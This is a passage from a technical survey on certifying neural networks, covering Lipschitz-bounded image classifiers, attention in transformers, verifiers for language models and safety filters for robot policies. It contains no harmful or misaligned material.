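An orthogonal matrix avoids the looseness of the product of norms because it changes no vector's length. Its defining property is WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. For the difference d between two inputs, this gives

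|Wd|² = dᵀWᵀWd = dᵀd = |d|²

A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal too, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 at any depth.

Ordinary training steps would soon make a matrix lose this property. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to restore or guarantee it. The Cayley transform, for example, starts from a matrix B whose entries change sign when rows and columns are exchanged, and computes

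W = (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹

The result is always orthogonal, so a training program can adjust B freely. For a 2 × 2 matrix B with zeros on the diagonal and −2 and 2 elsewhere, W is a rotation by 90 degrees.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses a method that needs less computation for very large networks. At each training step, the method multiplies W by a matrix close to a small rotation, which keeps W almost orthogonal. The small errors accumulate, so once per pass through the training data it replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

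The other parts of the network must not stretch distances either. ReLU never stretches them, but it discards any change in a neuron that is off. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of three quarters of the numbers in a layer and leaves the rest unchanged. This preserves distances exactly if no number changes sign.

LipNeXt must also combine information from different parts of an image. Ordinary convolutions do this, but they can lose information, as when averaging neighbouring pixels turns a fine checkerboard into uniform grey. Hu and colleagues proved that, when the image wraps around at its edges, a single-channel filter preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign, so LipNeXt shifts a quarter of its channels by one position. Without these shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from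 85.0% to 62.2%.

### Results up to two billion parameters

The largest LipNeXt models gave these results:

| Data | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at a larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, extra data | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% at 108/255 |
| CIFAR-100, extra data | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% at 108/255 |
| ImageNet, trained for radius 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |
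| ImageNet, trained for radius 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | 22.4% at 1 |

The extra data are artificial images from another network. Without them, a LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters certified 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255. SDP-CROWN proved 63.5% of images safe on ConvLarge at a radius less than a quarter as large. The networks and test images differ, but a designer who wants a certificate at this scale will probably gain more from choosing suitable layers than from using a better verifier.

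Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt improves on earlier Lipschitz models on ImageNet by 8 percentage points at radius 1 and 3 points at radius 36/255. The only earlier model in the comparison at radius 1 has 51 million parameters. At 36/255, the best earlier model, BRONet, reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and extra data. LipNeXt leads that model by only 0.5 points with about 23 times as many parameters, but it used no extra data. When neither model uses extra data, LipNeXt leads by 3.6 points.

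Larger models help, but the gains are modest. On 400 of the ImageNet categories, widening the layers to go from 64 million to one billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 brought no improvement. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, a model four times as large had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy at the largest radius, 43.3% instead of 45.9%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset.

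Training a network to have a small Lipschitz constant lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt classifies 57% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with more than 70% for VGG-16, a design from 2014. Training for radius 1 instead of 36/255 lowers accuracy by another 16 percentage points. Images from different categories can lie close together, and a network with a small Lipschitz constant can't give them very different scores.

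Rounding errors can also affect these certificates. LipNeXt has 96 orthogonal matrices, three in each of its 32 blocks. If rounding made every matrix lengthen vectors by up to 0.1%, the product of their norms could reach about 1.10, and a certificate that assumes L = 1 could overstate the radius by 10%. Applying Gram iteration to each finished matrix would give a safe value of L to use instead.

### How small the radii are

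With pixel values from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by one level moves it by a Euclidean distance of

√150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52

The common benchmark radius of 36/255, about 0.14, allows a change of less than a tenth of a level in every colour value of the image at once, or of 36 levels in a single colour value of one pixel. Random camera noise with a standard deviation of one level moves the image by about 11 times this radius.

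Even a radius of 1 doesn't allow every pixel to change by one level. It also excludes the skid mark in the taxiing example, since turning two white greyscale pixels black changes the image by a distance of √2, about 1.41.

The same radius allows a larger change per pixel in a smaller image. CIFAR images have only 3,072 values, so 36/255 allows a change of about 0.65 levels in each, and 108/255 allows almost two. Certified accuracies on CIFAR and ImageNet at the same radius are therefore for different amounts of noise per pixel.

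These limits apply to every pattern of change, including the most harmful one. Random noise rarely has that pattern, so a network may tolerate far more noise than its certificate covers.

### Training on interval bounds

A designer can also train a network so that interval arithmetic gives tight bounds. For each training image, the program passes a small box around the image through the network. It takes the lowest possible score for the correct category and the highest possible score for each of the others, then adjusts the weights to improve this worst case. As with CT-BaB, the training adapts the network to the method that will later verify it.

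The valve function shows how different weights can tighten the bounds without changing the function. In its original form, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), plain intervals give [0, 2] on the region [0, 1], where the true value is 1. The same function can also be written as

1 − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x − 1)

On [0, 1] both neurons are now off, and interval arithmetic gives exactly 1. But the looseness has moved to [−2, −1], where the new form gives [−1, 1] and the original gives exactly 0.

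Changing the weights in this way isn't enough if the training data include both regions. Training can still narrow the intervals by flattening the function, but this reduces accuracy because it also shrinks the score differences that separate the categories. Mirman and colleagues showed that interval analysis always misses some true specifications, which suggests that larger networks can't remove this conflict entirely.

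Designers can limit the loss of accuracy by giving the interval bounds only a small weight in training. Kaulen and colleagues describe two small CIFAR-10 networks that the α,β-CROWN team trained mainly on harmful examples found by search. One was also trained with an interval term, weighted at 0.01. Its clean accuracy was 62.2%, compared with 59.8% for the other, so a term this small need not ruin accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the term's effect, because the networks also differ in size and training radius.

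### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and returns the most frequent answer. Because it only runs the network, it needs no bounds on the weights and works with any architecture. Its certificate applies to this vote, and the original network may still change its answer within the certified radius.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the standard certificate in 2019. If the noise in each value is normal with standard deviation σ, and the winning category has a probability of at least p, the vote can't change within

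r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The worst case is a flat boundary between two categories. If noise crosses such a boundary only 1% of the time, the image is 2.33σ from it.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the method estimates a lower bound from a sample of noisy copies. If all 1,000 copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. If all 10,000 copies agree, the radius is 3.20σ, so ten times as much computation increases the radius by only 30%. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the images harder to classify. Some versions use a second network to remove the noise before classification.

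Hu and colleagues say the method usually needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, which is why most evaluations use at most 1,000 images. They also argue that even an error rate below 0.1% rules the method out for security-critical uses. For a controller, the number of runs is probably the bigger obstacle. A controller that acts 20 times a second would need 200,000 runs a second to certify each decision with 10,000 samples. Allowing a 0.1% chance of error per decision would also permit one false certificate every 50 seconds on average, although the actual rate could be much lower.

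The verification competition now also includes statistical methods. NNV can use conformal prediction on large networks, and probably did so for CIFAR-100 in 2025, where it reported that 190 of 200 properties were true. All 19 NNV answers that counted as wrong under the rounding tolerance were among those 190.

### What a certificate would mean for a controller

Many controllers output a number, such as a steering angle, instead of a category. For these, a Lipschitz bound limits how far sensor noise can move the command. Suppose a camera-based network estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline, and its estimate changes by at most 0.1 metres when the image changes by a distance of 1. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by up to one grey level then changes the estimate by at most 0.15 metres. A network with such a low constant can be accurate only if images from clearly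 different positions are far apart. If moving the aircraft by one metre changes the image by a distance of 10, a constant of 0.1 is just high enough for the estimate to change by one metre too.

Smoothing can give a similar limit for any network whose commands stay within a fixed range. The command averaged over the noise has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.4 times the width of that range, divided by σ. For steering between −30 and 30 degrees and σ = 0.5, this bound is 48 degrees per unit of distance, so an input change of 36/255 moves the average by at most 7 degrees. Estimating the average from a finite sample adds random error.

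None of these bounds shows that the command is right. A network that always steers straight ahead is unaffected by sensor noise, but it will leave the runway if the aircraft starts at an angle. A classifier can likewise have a large certified radius around an image it misclassifies. Certified accuracy does not count such images as successes because the test set is labeled, but a controller in operation has no correct answers to compare with.

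## Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to bound than an image classifier like LipNeXt because their central operation, self-attention, can increase the distance between two inputs by an arbitrarily large factor.

### How attention works

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector called its embedding. It then uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

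Self-attention combines information from different tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector x_i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The dot product of one token's query with another's key, divided by √d, gives a score for the pair, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns the scores for token i into weights that add up to 1:

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

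The output for token i is the weighted average of the values, Σ_j w_ij v_j. A transformer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. A small fully connected network then processes each token separately, and the two steps repeat for many layers.

### Why dot-product attention has no finite constant

Dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz bound because its scores multiply one token by another. Softmax itself is Lipschitz, and Luo and colleagues show that its constant is exactly 1/2, although earlier papers had given it as 1.

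Suppose each token is a single number and all three weight matrices equal 1. The tokens are 0, a and −a. All the scores for the first token are 0, so each token gets a weight of 1/3 and the output is 0. If the first token changes to a small number ε, its scores with the other two become εa and −εa. The weights shift towards a, and the output becomes about

ε(1 + 2a²)/3

The slope is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. Since a can be any number, no finite L bounds the slope.

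*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) traces the problem to this case, where a token's vector is zero and its weights don't depend on the other tokens. It proposes L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with a score that falls as the distance between query and key grows. In the example with a = 10, the two distant tokens then get almost no weight and the slope is about 1. L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if queries and keys use the same weight matrix, but may not if they use different ones.

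### Bounds for tokens of limited size

Ordinary attention does have a finite constant if every token's vector has a length of at most r. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, give a bound that Castin and colleagues proved in 2024 for one head and n tokens:

L ≤ √3 · |W| · √( |A|² r⁴ (4n + 1) + n )

Here W is the matrix that produces the values, A combines the query and key matrices, and the bars stand for the spectral norm. If both norms are 1, the bound takes these values:

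| Largest token length r | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 387 |
| 10 | 3,468 | 34,642 |

For long token vectors, the bound grows with r², as the slope in the example grows with a². It also grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If all n tokens place nearly all their attention weight on one token, moving that token by 1 moves every output by about 1, so the combined output moves a Euclidean distance of about √n.

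Meyer and colleagues report that √n is the true rate of growth as long as n is at most 1 + exp(2r²γ), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. With γ = 1, this limit is only 8 tokens for r = 1, but about 66 million for r = 3. For longer texts, they cite a second bound, which doesn't depend on n at all:

L ≤ |W| · (1 + 3|A|r²) · exp(2|A|r²)

With both norms equal to 1 and r = 1, this gives 29.6, which is lower than the first bound for any text of more than 58 tokens. With r = 3, it gives 1.8 billion, while the first bound gives about 3,100 for 10,000 tokens.

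Most transformers limit the size of token vectors through layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. But the rescaling is steep near zero. In its simplest form, x/|x|, it turns 0.001 and −0.001 into 1 and −1. Programs usually add a small number to avoid dividing by zero, as in x/√(x² + 0.00001), which has a slope of about 316 at zero. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) points out that LipsFormer, an earlier transformer designed to have a Lipschitz bound, may have none in practice because its official code sets this number to zero in one of its normalisation steps.

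### How depth multiplies the bound

Attention and the small network after it each sit in a residual block, which adds its result B(x) to its input and outputs x + B(x). The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. If B has constant 1, the block's constant is therefore at most 2, and for 64 blocks in sequence the bound is

2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹

A network reaches this value if B(x) = x in every block, because each block then doubles all distances. If B(x) = −x/2, each block halves them, but the rule gives a bound of 1.5 per block, or about 2 × 10¹¹ for all 64. Like the small-gain condition, the rule ignores the direction of the response.

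A weighted average avoids the growth. With N blocks, each one can output

(1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·B(x)

This has Lipschitz constant 1 if B does. Even if every B has constant 2, the bound for the whole network stays below 2.72, however many blocks there are.

### Training transformers with a fixed bound

Newhouse and colleagues built transformers from such blocks and limited the weights throughout training. They also removed layer normalisation and divided the attention scores by d instead of √d. If a query and a key point in the same direction and have entries of about 1, their dot product is about d, so dividing by d keeps the score near 1.

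After every training step, their program brings the norm of each weight matrix back under a chosen limit σ. One method, spectral normalisation, scales down the whole matrix. Another, spectral soft cap, mainly reduces the stretching in directions where the matrix stretches vectors too much. Both work well with Muon, a training algorithm whose updates have a known maximum norm η. With Muon, even ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the matrix by a fraction λη at each step, strictly limits the norm to 1/λ, because at that norm the decay removes η, the most that an update can add.

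Computing the bound for the finished network takes two passes. The first bounds the size of the token vectors at every layer, and the second uses those size bounds to bound each attention step. If σ is above 1, the size bounds can grow from layer to layer, and the attention bounds grow with them.

The approach worked well on a small scale. A transformer with about two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and predicted 60% of characters correctly. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues note that the baseline may not be carefully tuned.

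The results for models with 145 million parameters were much worse. These models predict tokens of internet text, so their accuracy is not comparable with the Shakespeare result.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| σ = 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| σ = 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| σ = 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

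The model with a bound of 10 had a loss of 5.05, compared with 3.28 for the baseline. On average, it was as uncertain as if choosing among 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. The model that matched the baseline needed four times as much training text, and its bound has no practical use.

The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is probably far above the true constant. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation (a number computed inside the network) exceeded 160. But no sample can show how steep the network is on other inputs. Newhouse and colleagues calculated the bound by combining the constants of the components, and they suggest that methods like LipSDP could tighten it. The weight limits also helped the models train stably without layer normalisation, and the redesigned model failed to train without the limits.

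Even a bound of 10 barely limits how much a change of wording can affect the output. Newhouse and colleagues measure a vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry, and limit every embedding to a size of 1. Replacing one token can therefore change the input by up to 2, so the scores can change by up to 20 under this bound. A rise of 20 in a single token's score multiplies its odds by about 485 million.

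### Attention with a constant of 1

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, design attention layers that keep the constant at 1 by subtracting the weighted average instead of adding it. For a token x and a context of tokens y_j, the layer computes

x − η · Σ_j w_j A y_j

where the weights w_j come from the scores x · A y_j, and η is a step size.

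Suppose the context consists of the numbers a and −a, and A = 1. The weighted average is then a·tanh(ax), whose slope lies between 0 and a². Adding it to x gives a slope of up to 1 + a². Subtracting η times the average instead keeps the slope between −1 and 1 if η is at most 2/a². In general, η can be at most 2 divided by the largest possible value of |Ay|². For a = 100 in the example, the limit is 0.0002, so large tokens require a very small step. The designer must also know how large the tokens can be at every layer.

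The constant of 1 applies when x changes and the context stays the same. If the context changes, the constant is finite but may be much larger than 1, and it depends on the input region and the number of layers. Furuya and colleagues measure changes to the context by the average distance its tokens have to move. Moving one of 1,000 tokens by a distance of 1 therefore counts as a change of 0.001, which keeps the bound independent of the text's length.

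They also prove that, on a bounded region, these transformers can approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 in x and a chosen constant C in the context. This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a function with these constants can predict text well.

### Output ranges of small vision transformers

Verifiers can also bound a transformer's outputs directly. VNN-COMP tests this on two vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. One has two layers and the other has three, and both have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. They classify 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 images, which one network cuts into 4 patches and the other into 16.

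The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made these networks shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides each token by a quantity that depends on the token itself. Batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training, so it is an affine function that linear bounds can represent exactly.

Attention is still harder to bound than ReLU because it multiplies two uncertain numbers. For x and y between −1 and 1, one of the best linear lower bounds on xy is x + y − 1, and one of the best upper bounds is x − y + 1. At x = y = 0, these bounds are −1 and 1, although the product is 0. If both ranges are ten times as wide, the gap at zero is a hundred times as wide, whereas for ReLU it would be only ten times as wide.

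Softmax adds a dependency problem because its weights must add up to 1, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent. With two tokens whose scores both lie between −1 and 1, each weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. If both tokens have value 1, the output is exactly 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 0.24 to 1.76.

In each test instance, a program must determine whether the network's category for an image can change when every colour value varies by up to one level out of 255. For each network, the developers chose 100 images that they couldn't prove safe with simple linear bounds and for which a search had found no counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances within the limit of 100 seconds per instance. Vibecheck proved 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. No program found a counterexample.

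In the same year, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 instances on the CIFAR-100 test set, although those networks have more than 30 times as many parameters. The comparison is rough because the two sets' developers selected images differently, but it agrees with the theory that attention is harder to bound than convolutions and ReLUs.

ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, which would be by far the best result, but there are good reasons to doubt it. On the much simpler SAT ReLU networks, ACT proved only one of the 50 true properties, and on CIFAR-100 it proved 35 while α,β-CROWN proved 127. It also gave ten wrong answers on other test sets. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the vision-transformer test set may not expose faulty proofs.

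### The probability of an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, choosing each token according to the probabilities and adding it to the text before computing the next. If it always chooses the token with the highest score, a tiny change in the scores can alter one token and, through it, the rest of the answer. A Lipschitz bound on the scores therefore doesn't limit how different two answers can be.

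A Lipschitz bound can limit how much the probabilities of a language model's answers differ between two prompts. Suppose that, after any shared beginning of an answer, the probability of any set of next tokens differs by at most 0.001 between the prompts. For answers of 500 tokens, the probability of any set of answers then differs by at most about 0.39. Small differences in next-token predictions can therefore add up to quite different behaviour in long answers.

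For a single prompt, a user can bound the probability of an unwanted answer without approximating the network. The model gives the exact probability of each next token, apart from rounding, so the user can follow the most likely continuations and add up their probabilities. Suppose an answer must not contain a digit. The first token is "yes" with probability 0.6, "no" with 0.3, a digit with 0.02 and something else with 0.08. After "yes", the answer ends with probability 0.9, and the next token is a digit with probability 0.01. After "no", the answer ends with probability 0.95, and the next token is never a digit.

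The finished answers without a digit have a total probability of 0.54 + 0.285 = 0.825, and the answers that already contain a digit have a total probability of 0.02 + 0.006 = 0.026. The probability that the answer contains a digit is therefore between 0.026 and 1 − 0.825 = 0.175. Following more continuations narrows this range.

*BEAVER* (2025), a verifier for language models by Suresh and colleagues, uses a search of this kind. It handles properties for which, if a partial answer violates the property, every continuation does too, so the search doesn't need to extend that answer. It proves lower and upper bounds on the probability that the answer to a given prompt satisfies the property. The bounds apply only to that prompt, and they stay far apart if the probability is spread over many answers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token answers.

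### Shorter proofs from knowing how a model works

A proof about every possible prompt has to avoid running the model on each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to construct such proofs for transformers with one layer and one attention head, trained to name the largest number in a short list. This task has a precise right answer, so they could prove a lower bound on the share of all lists that a model gets right.

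With 64 possible numbers and four in each list, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. For lists of ten, the same method would need about 10¹⁸ runs.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights. In these models, the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the output matrix favours the number with the most weight. This allows a shorter proof, because the numbers below the largest can cause a mistake only by taking weight away from it or by raising the score of a wrong answer. The proof can check the largest number, the last number in the list (which supplies the query) and the most harmful competitor, and assume that the remaining places hold copies of these three. There are only 64³, or about 262,000, such combinations, not counting variations in the number of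 copies. The proved accuracy is somewhat lower than the true accuracy because most lists are less harmful than the worst case.

Proofs can be shortened further by not calculating every attention score. They instead approximate the scores with a simple rule, for example that the score rises steadily with the number, and bound the error. Gross and colleagues found no pattern in these errors, so the proofs had to assume the worst case. For example, 1,024 errors of 0.01 each typically add up to about 0.3 if their signs are random, but a bound that ignores the signs has to allow for 10.24. Several matrices in the transformer have such errors, and multiplying the matrices compounds them. The shortest proofs therefore guaranteed far lower accuracy than the models actually had.

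Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally needed a better understanding of the model, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. These results are encouraging for models that researchers can describe almost completely. Researchers can describe only small parts of a large language model, so the unexplained remainder would probably dominate any bound.

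### BlockCert: certified copies of language models

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) applies certificates to real language models with up to about three billion parameters. It copies each residual block into a simple, explicit format, runs the original and the copy on a set of prompts, and records the largest difference between their outputs. The certificate also contains digital fingerprints of the files, so anyone can repeat the measurement and check that the certificate refers to the same model.

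In Andric's experiments, the copies have the same structure and weights as the original blocks, so the differences come only from numerical details of the two programs. For the first block of GPT-2 small, measured on two prompts, the average error was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. For TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), the copied model's average prediction quality on difficult prompts was almost identical to the original's. The experiments show that the copying works, but not that a simpler description can replace a block.

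The mathematical part is a theorem that Andric proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Suppose that block i and its copy differ by at most ε_i on every possible input, and that both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L_i. The complete models then differ by at most

Σ_i ε_i · L_(i+1) · L_(i+2) · … · L_last

because each later block can stretch an error made earlier. If every constant is at most 1, the errors simply add up.

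The theorem is correct, but Andric has not proved that its two conditions hold for a real model. The measured errors cover only the tokens in the test prompts. Andric states that no one has yet proved that all the blocks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The paper treats this condition as an assumption, supported by upper bounds calculated from the weights and by certified local bounds for some of the small networks that follow attention.

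The error bound for the whole model depends heavily on the Lipschitz constants assumed for its blocks. Suppose each of TinyLlama's 22 blocks has an error of one millionth. With constants of 1, the complete models differ by at most 0.000022. The bound rises to about 4 with constants of 2, and to about 10¹⁵ with constants of 10.

The theorem isn't needed for the test prompts, because running both models on them shows the difference directly. It would be useful for new prompts, but the error bounds are unproved for those. If the copy were perfect, any later proof about it would also apply to the original, but the match alone guarantees nothing about what the model writes.

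### What to prove about text

The verifiers fail on many instances of the vision transformers because their bounds are loose, even though the specification is clear. For most questions about text, even exact bounds would not help, because nobody has defined the property to prove.

One difficulty is choosing the input region, because most points between two tokens' embeddings don't correspond to any token, whereas an image with slightly different pixel values is still an image. A small ball around an embedding may contain no other token. A larger ball may include a synonym, but also a word with the opposite meaning, since words that appear in similar sentences often have similar embeddings. Inserting the word "not" isn't a small change to the input embeddings either, because it moves every later token by one position.

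A list of allowed substitutions precisely defines the region of inputs to verify. If each of 20 words in a sentence has four acceptable synonyms, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions of the sentence. A verifier can enclose them all in a box by taking the lowest and highest value of each entry in the embeddings. A proof for the box covers every version, but not rewordings that the list leaves out.

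The safeNLP test set in VNN-COMP uses a similar idea for whole sentences. Its two networks recognise questions that matter for safety. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other detects medical questions. The developers generated variations of each sentence by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turned each variation into a vector, which the test set represents with 30 numbers. The input region is the smallest box containing all these vectors, and the network must give every point in the box the same label.

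In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662. Each network has only about 4,200 parameters, so loose bounds are no longer a problem here, but it is still unclear what the results mean for real sentences. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and most of it is far from any of the sentences that define it, so a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces. A proof covers only the box, and a new phrasing of the same question may produce a vector outside it.

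The output is harder still to specify. An aircraft's unsafe states are those within a certain distance of another aircraft, but no formula separates harmful answers from harmless ones. The same sentence about a drug dose can help a nurse and endanger someone else. A developer could use a second network to score answers for harm and prove that the score stays low. The proof would cover only what the second network scores as harmful, much as the taxiing proof covers only the images that its generator can produce.

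Some properties of text have exact definitions. For example, a program can check whether an answer contains a particular password, follows a required format or calls a forbidden function. For such properties, a proved bound on the probability of an answer has a clear meaning. A developer can also run the check on every answer before releasing it, without proving anything about the network.

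## Large robot policies: certifying a guard instead of the network

Checking each output before it takes effect is also the main way to get guarantees for large robot policies. The check is easier to define for a robot than for text, because equations of motion predict where a command will move the arm.

### How large the networks are

A robot policy is a controller. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are networks trained on images and text and then trained further to output robot commands. Kadam and Parsa (2026) report in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, while a newer group with under one billion runs on consumer graphics cards.

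In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a far larger policy around DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters, 4,000 times as many as the image classifier VGG-16. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a second network, the action head, to turn its internal features into movement. The action head starts from random noise and refines it in four steps into an action chunk, a short sequence of commands. Producing a chunk takes a median of 216 milliseconds on four H200 graphics processors. The policy plugged in a charger in nine of ten attempts, compared with four of ten for the same design with a 2-billion-parameter model, so developers have a reason to use larger networks.

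General-purpose models can also control robots. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to a simulated housework contest that uses an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 14 of the tasks. Outside researchers don't have that model's weights, so they can't compute any bound that depends on them.

### Whether anyone has bounded a whole policy

Nobody appears to have published a Lipschitz bound or an output range for a whole vision-language-action model (VLA). Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, note that many verifiers accept only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, while the best policies use transformers and diffusion models.

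The action head makes certification harder. Each of its four steps adds a quarter of a computed velocity to the current chunk. If the velocity has Lipschitz constant K, a step stretches distances by at most 1 + K/4, so for K = 10 the bound for all four steps is 3.5⁴, or about 150. The head also starts from normally distributed noise, which is unbounded, so a proof has to either cover arbitrarily large inputs or leave out a small share of cases.

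The main obstacle to using Lipschitz-bounded architectures for robot policies is probably the loss of ability that Newhouse and colleagues saw in their tightly bounded language model, rather than speed. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) says these architectures require too much computation for real-time control, but LipNeXt certifies an image with a single run of the network.

The closest thing to a certificate for a whole VLA treats the network as a black box. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who places a printed patch in the camera's view. The patch can show anything but must fit into a square of known size. The method uses a fixed set of masks that each blank out part of the image, and at least one mask completely covers the patch wherever it is.

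The program applies one mask and computes an action chunk. It then adds each mask in turn as a second mask and recomputes the chunk. One of these second masks hides the patch, so the chunk computed with it is the same as it would have been without the attack. If every recomputed chunk is within a tolerance of the first, the first chunk is close to an attack-free one, and the robot executes it. Otherwise the program tries a different first mask.

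With 36 masks, accepting the first candidate takes 38 runs of the policy. The certificate also doesn't cover changes outside the square, and an attack-free action can still cause a collision.

### Safety filters

A safety filter is a small program between the network and the motors. It changes the network's command only as much as needed to keep the robot within a safe set of states.

The engineer describes the safe set with a barrier function h, which is zero or positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. Unlike a Lyapunov function, which has to fall at every step, h only has to stay at or above zero. If u_net is the network's command and p(x, u) is the next state, the filter solves

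minimise |u − u_net|² subject to h(p(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x)

The constraint is the barrier condition, where the engineer chooses a γ above 0 and at most 1. If h(x) is nonnegative, so is the right-hand side, so the next state is safe too. The same argument applies at every later step, so the guarantee has no time limit.

Take a robot whose position changes by the command, x' = x + u, and which must not go beyond 1. Then h(x) = 1 − x, and with γ = 1 the barrier condition becomes

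u ≤ 1 − x

The filter therefore keeps the network's command if it is at most 1 − x and replaces it with 1 − x otherwise. At x = 0.7, a command of 0.5 becomes 0.3, and a command of 0.2 stays the same. A smaller γ makes the robot slow down earlier. With γ = 0.5, each step can cover at most half the remaining distance, so if the robot starts at 0 and the network always commands 1, the robot moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875.

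None of this depends on the network. Clamping every command to between −0.2 and 0.2 likewise gives any policy an exact output range, whether it has 300 neurons or 552 billion parameters. It doesn't give a Lipschitz bound, though, because a tiny change in the camera image could still switch the command from −0.2 to 0.2.

### What the proof now depends on

The filter's proof depends on the plant model. If the motor is 10% stronger than the model assumes, a command of 1 from x = 0 moves the robot to 1.1.

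The model must also account for the time between commands. Filters for robot arms usually use a continuous-time barrier condition, which lets h fall no faster than α times its current value. The simple robot's command is now a speed, and the condition limits its speed towards the boundary to α times the remaining distance. With α = 10 and a new command every 0.05 seconds, the robot covers at most half the remaining distance before the next command. If it held each command for 0.2 seconds, it could travel twice the remaining distance and cross the boundary.

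The filter also needs an accurate measurement of the state. If the measured position is 0.05 too low, the cap of 1 minus the measured position lets the robot reach 1.05. Subtracting the largest possible error from the cap fixes this, but larger errors can leave the filter with no safe command. Suppose the unstable plant x' = 1.2x + u has to stay between −1 and 1, and the measurement can be off by up to 0.9. If the measurement is 0, the true state can be anywhere from −0.9 to 0.9. With u = 0, the next state would be between −1.08 and 1.08. This range is 2.16 wide, and a command can only shift it, so no command can fit it into a safe interval of width 2. Lin and colleagues point out that a barrier function designed to withstand measurement errors may not exist if the errors are too large.

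Even with perfect measurements, a safe action must exist. A cart that moves at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If the wall is 1 metre away, the filter has nothing safe to choose. The barrier function must therefore include the speed, for example

h = distance to the wall − speed² / (2 × strongest braking)

If h starts at or above zero, braking as hard as possible will always stop the cart in time. Finding such a function is harder for an arm with many joints, and harder still if the obstacle can move towards the robot.

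### A filter on a real robot arm

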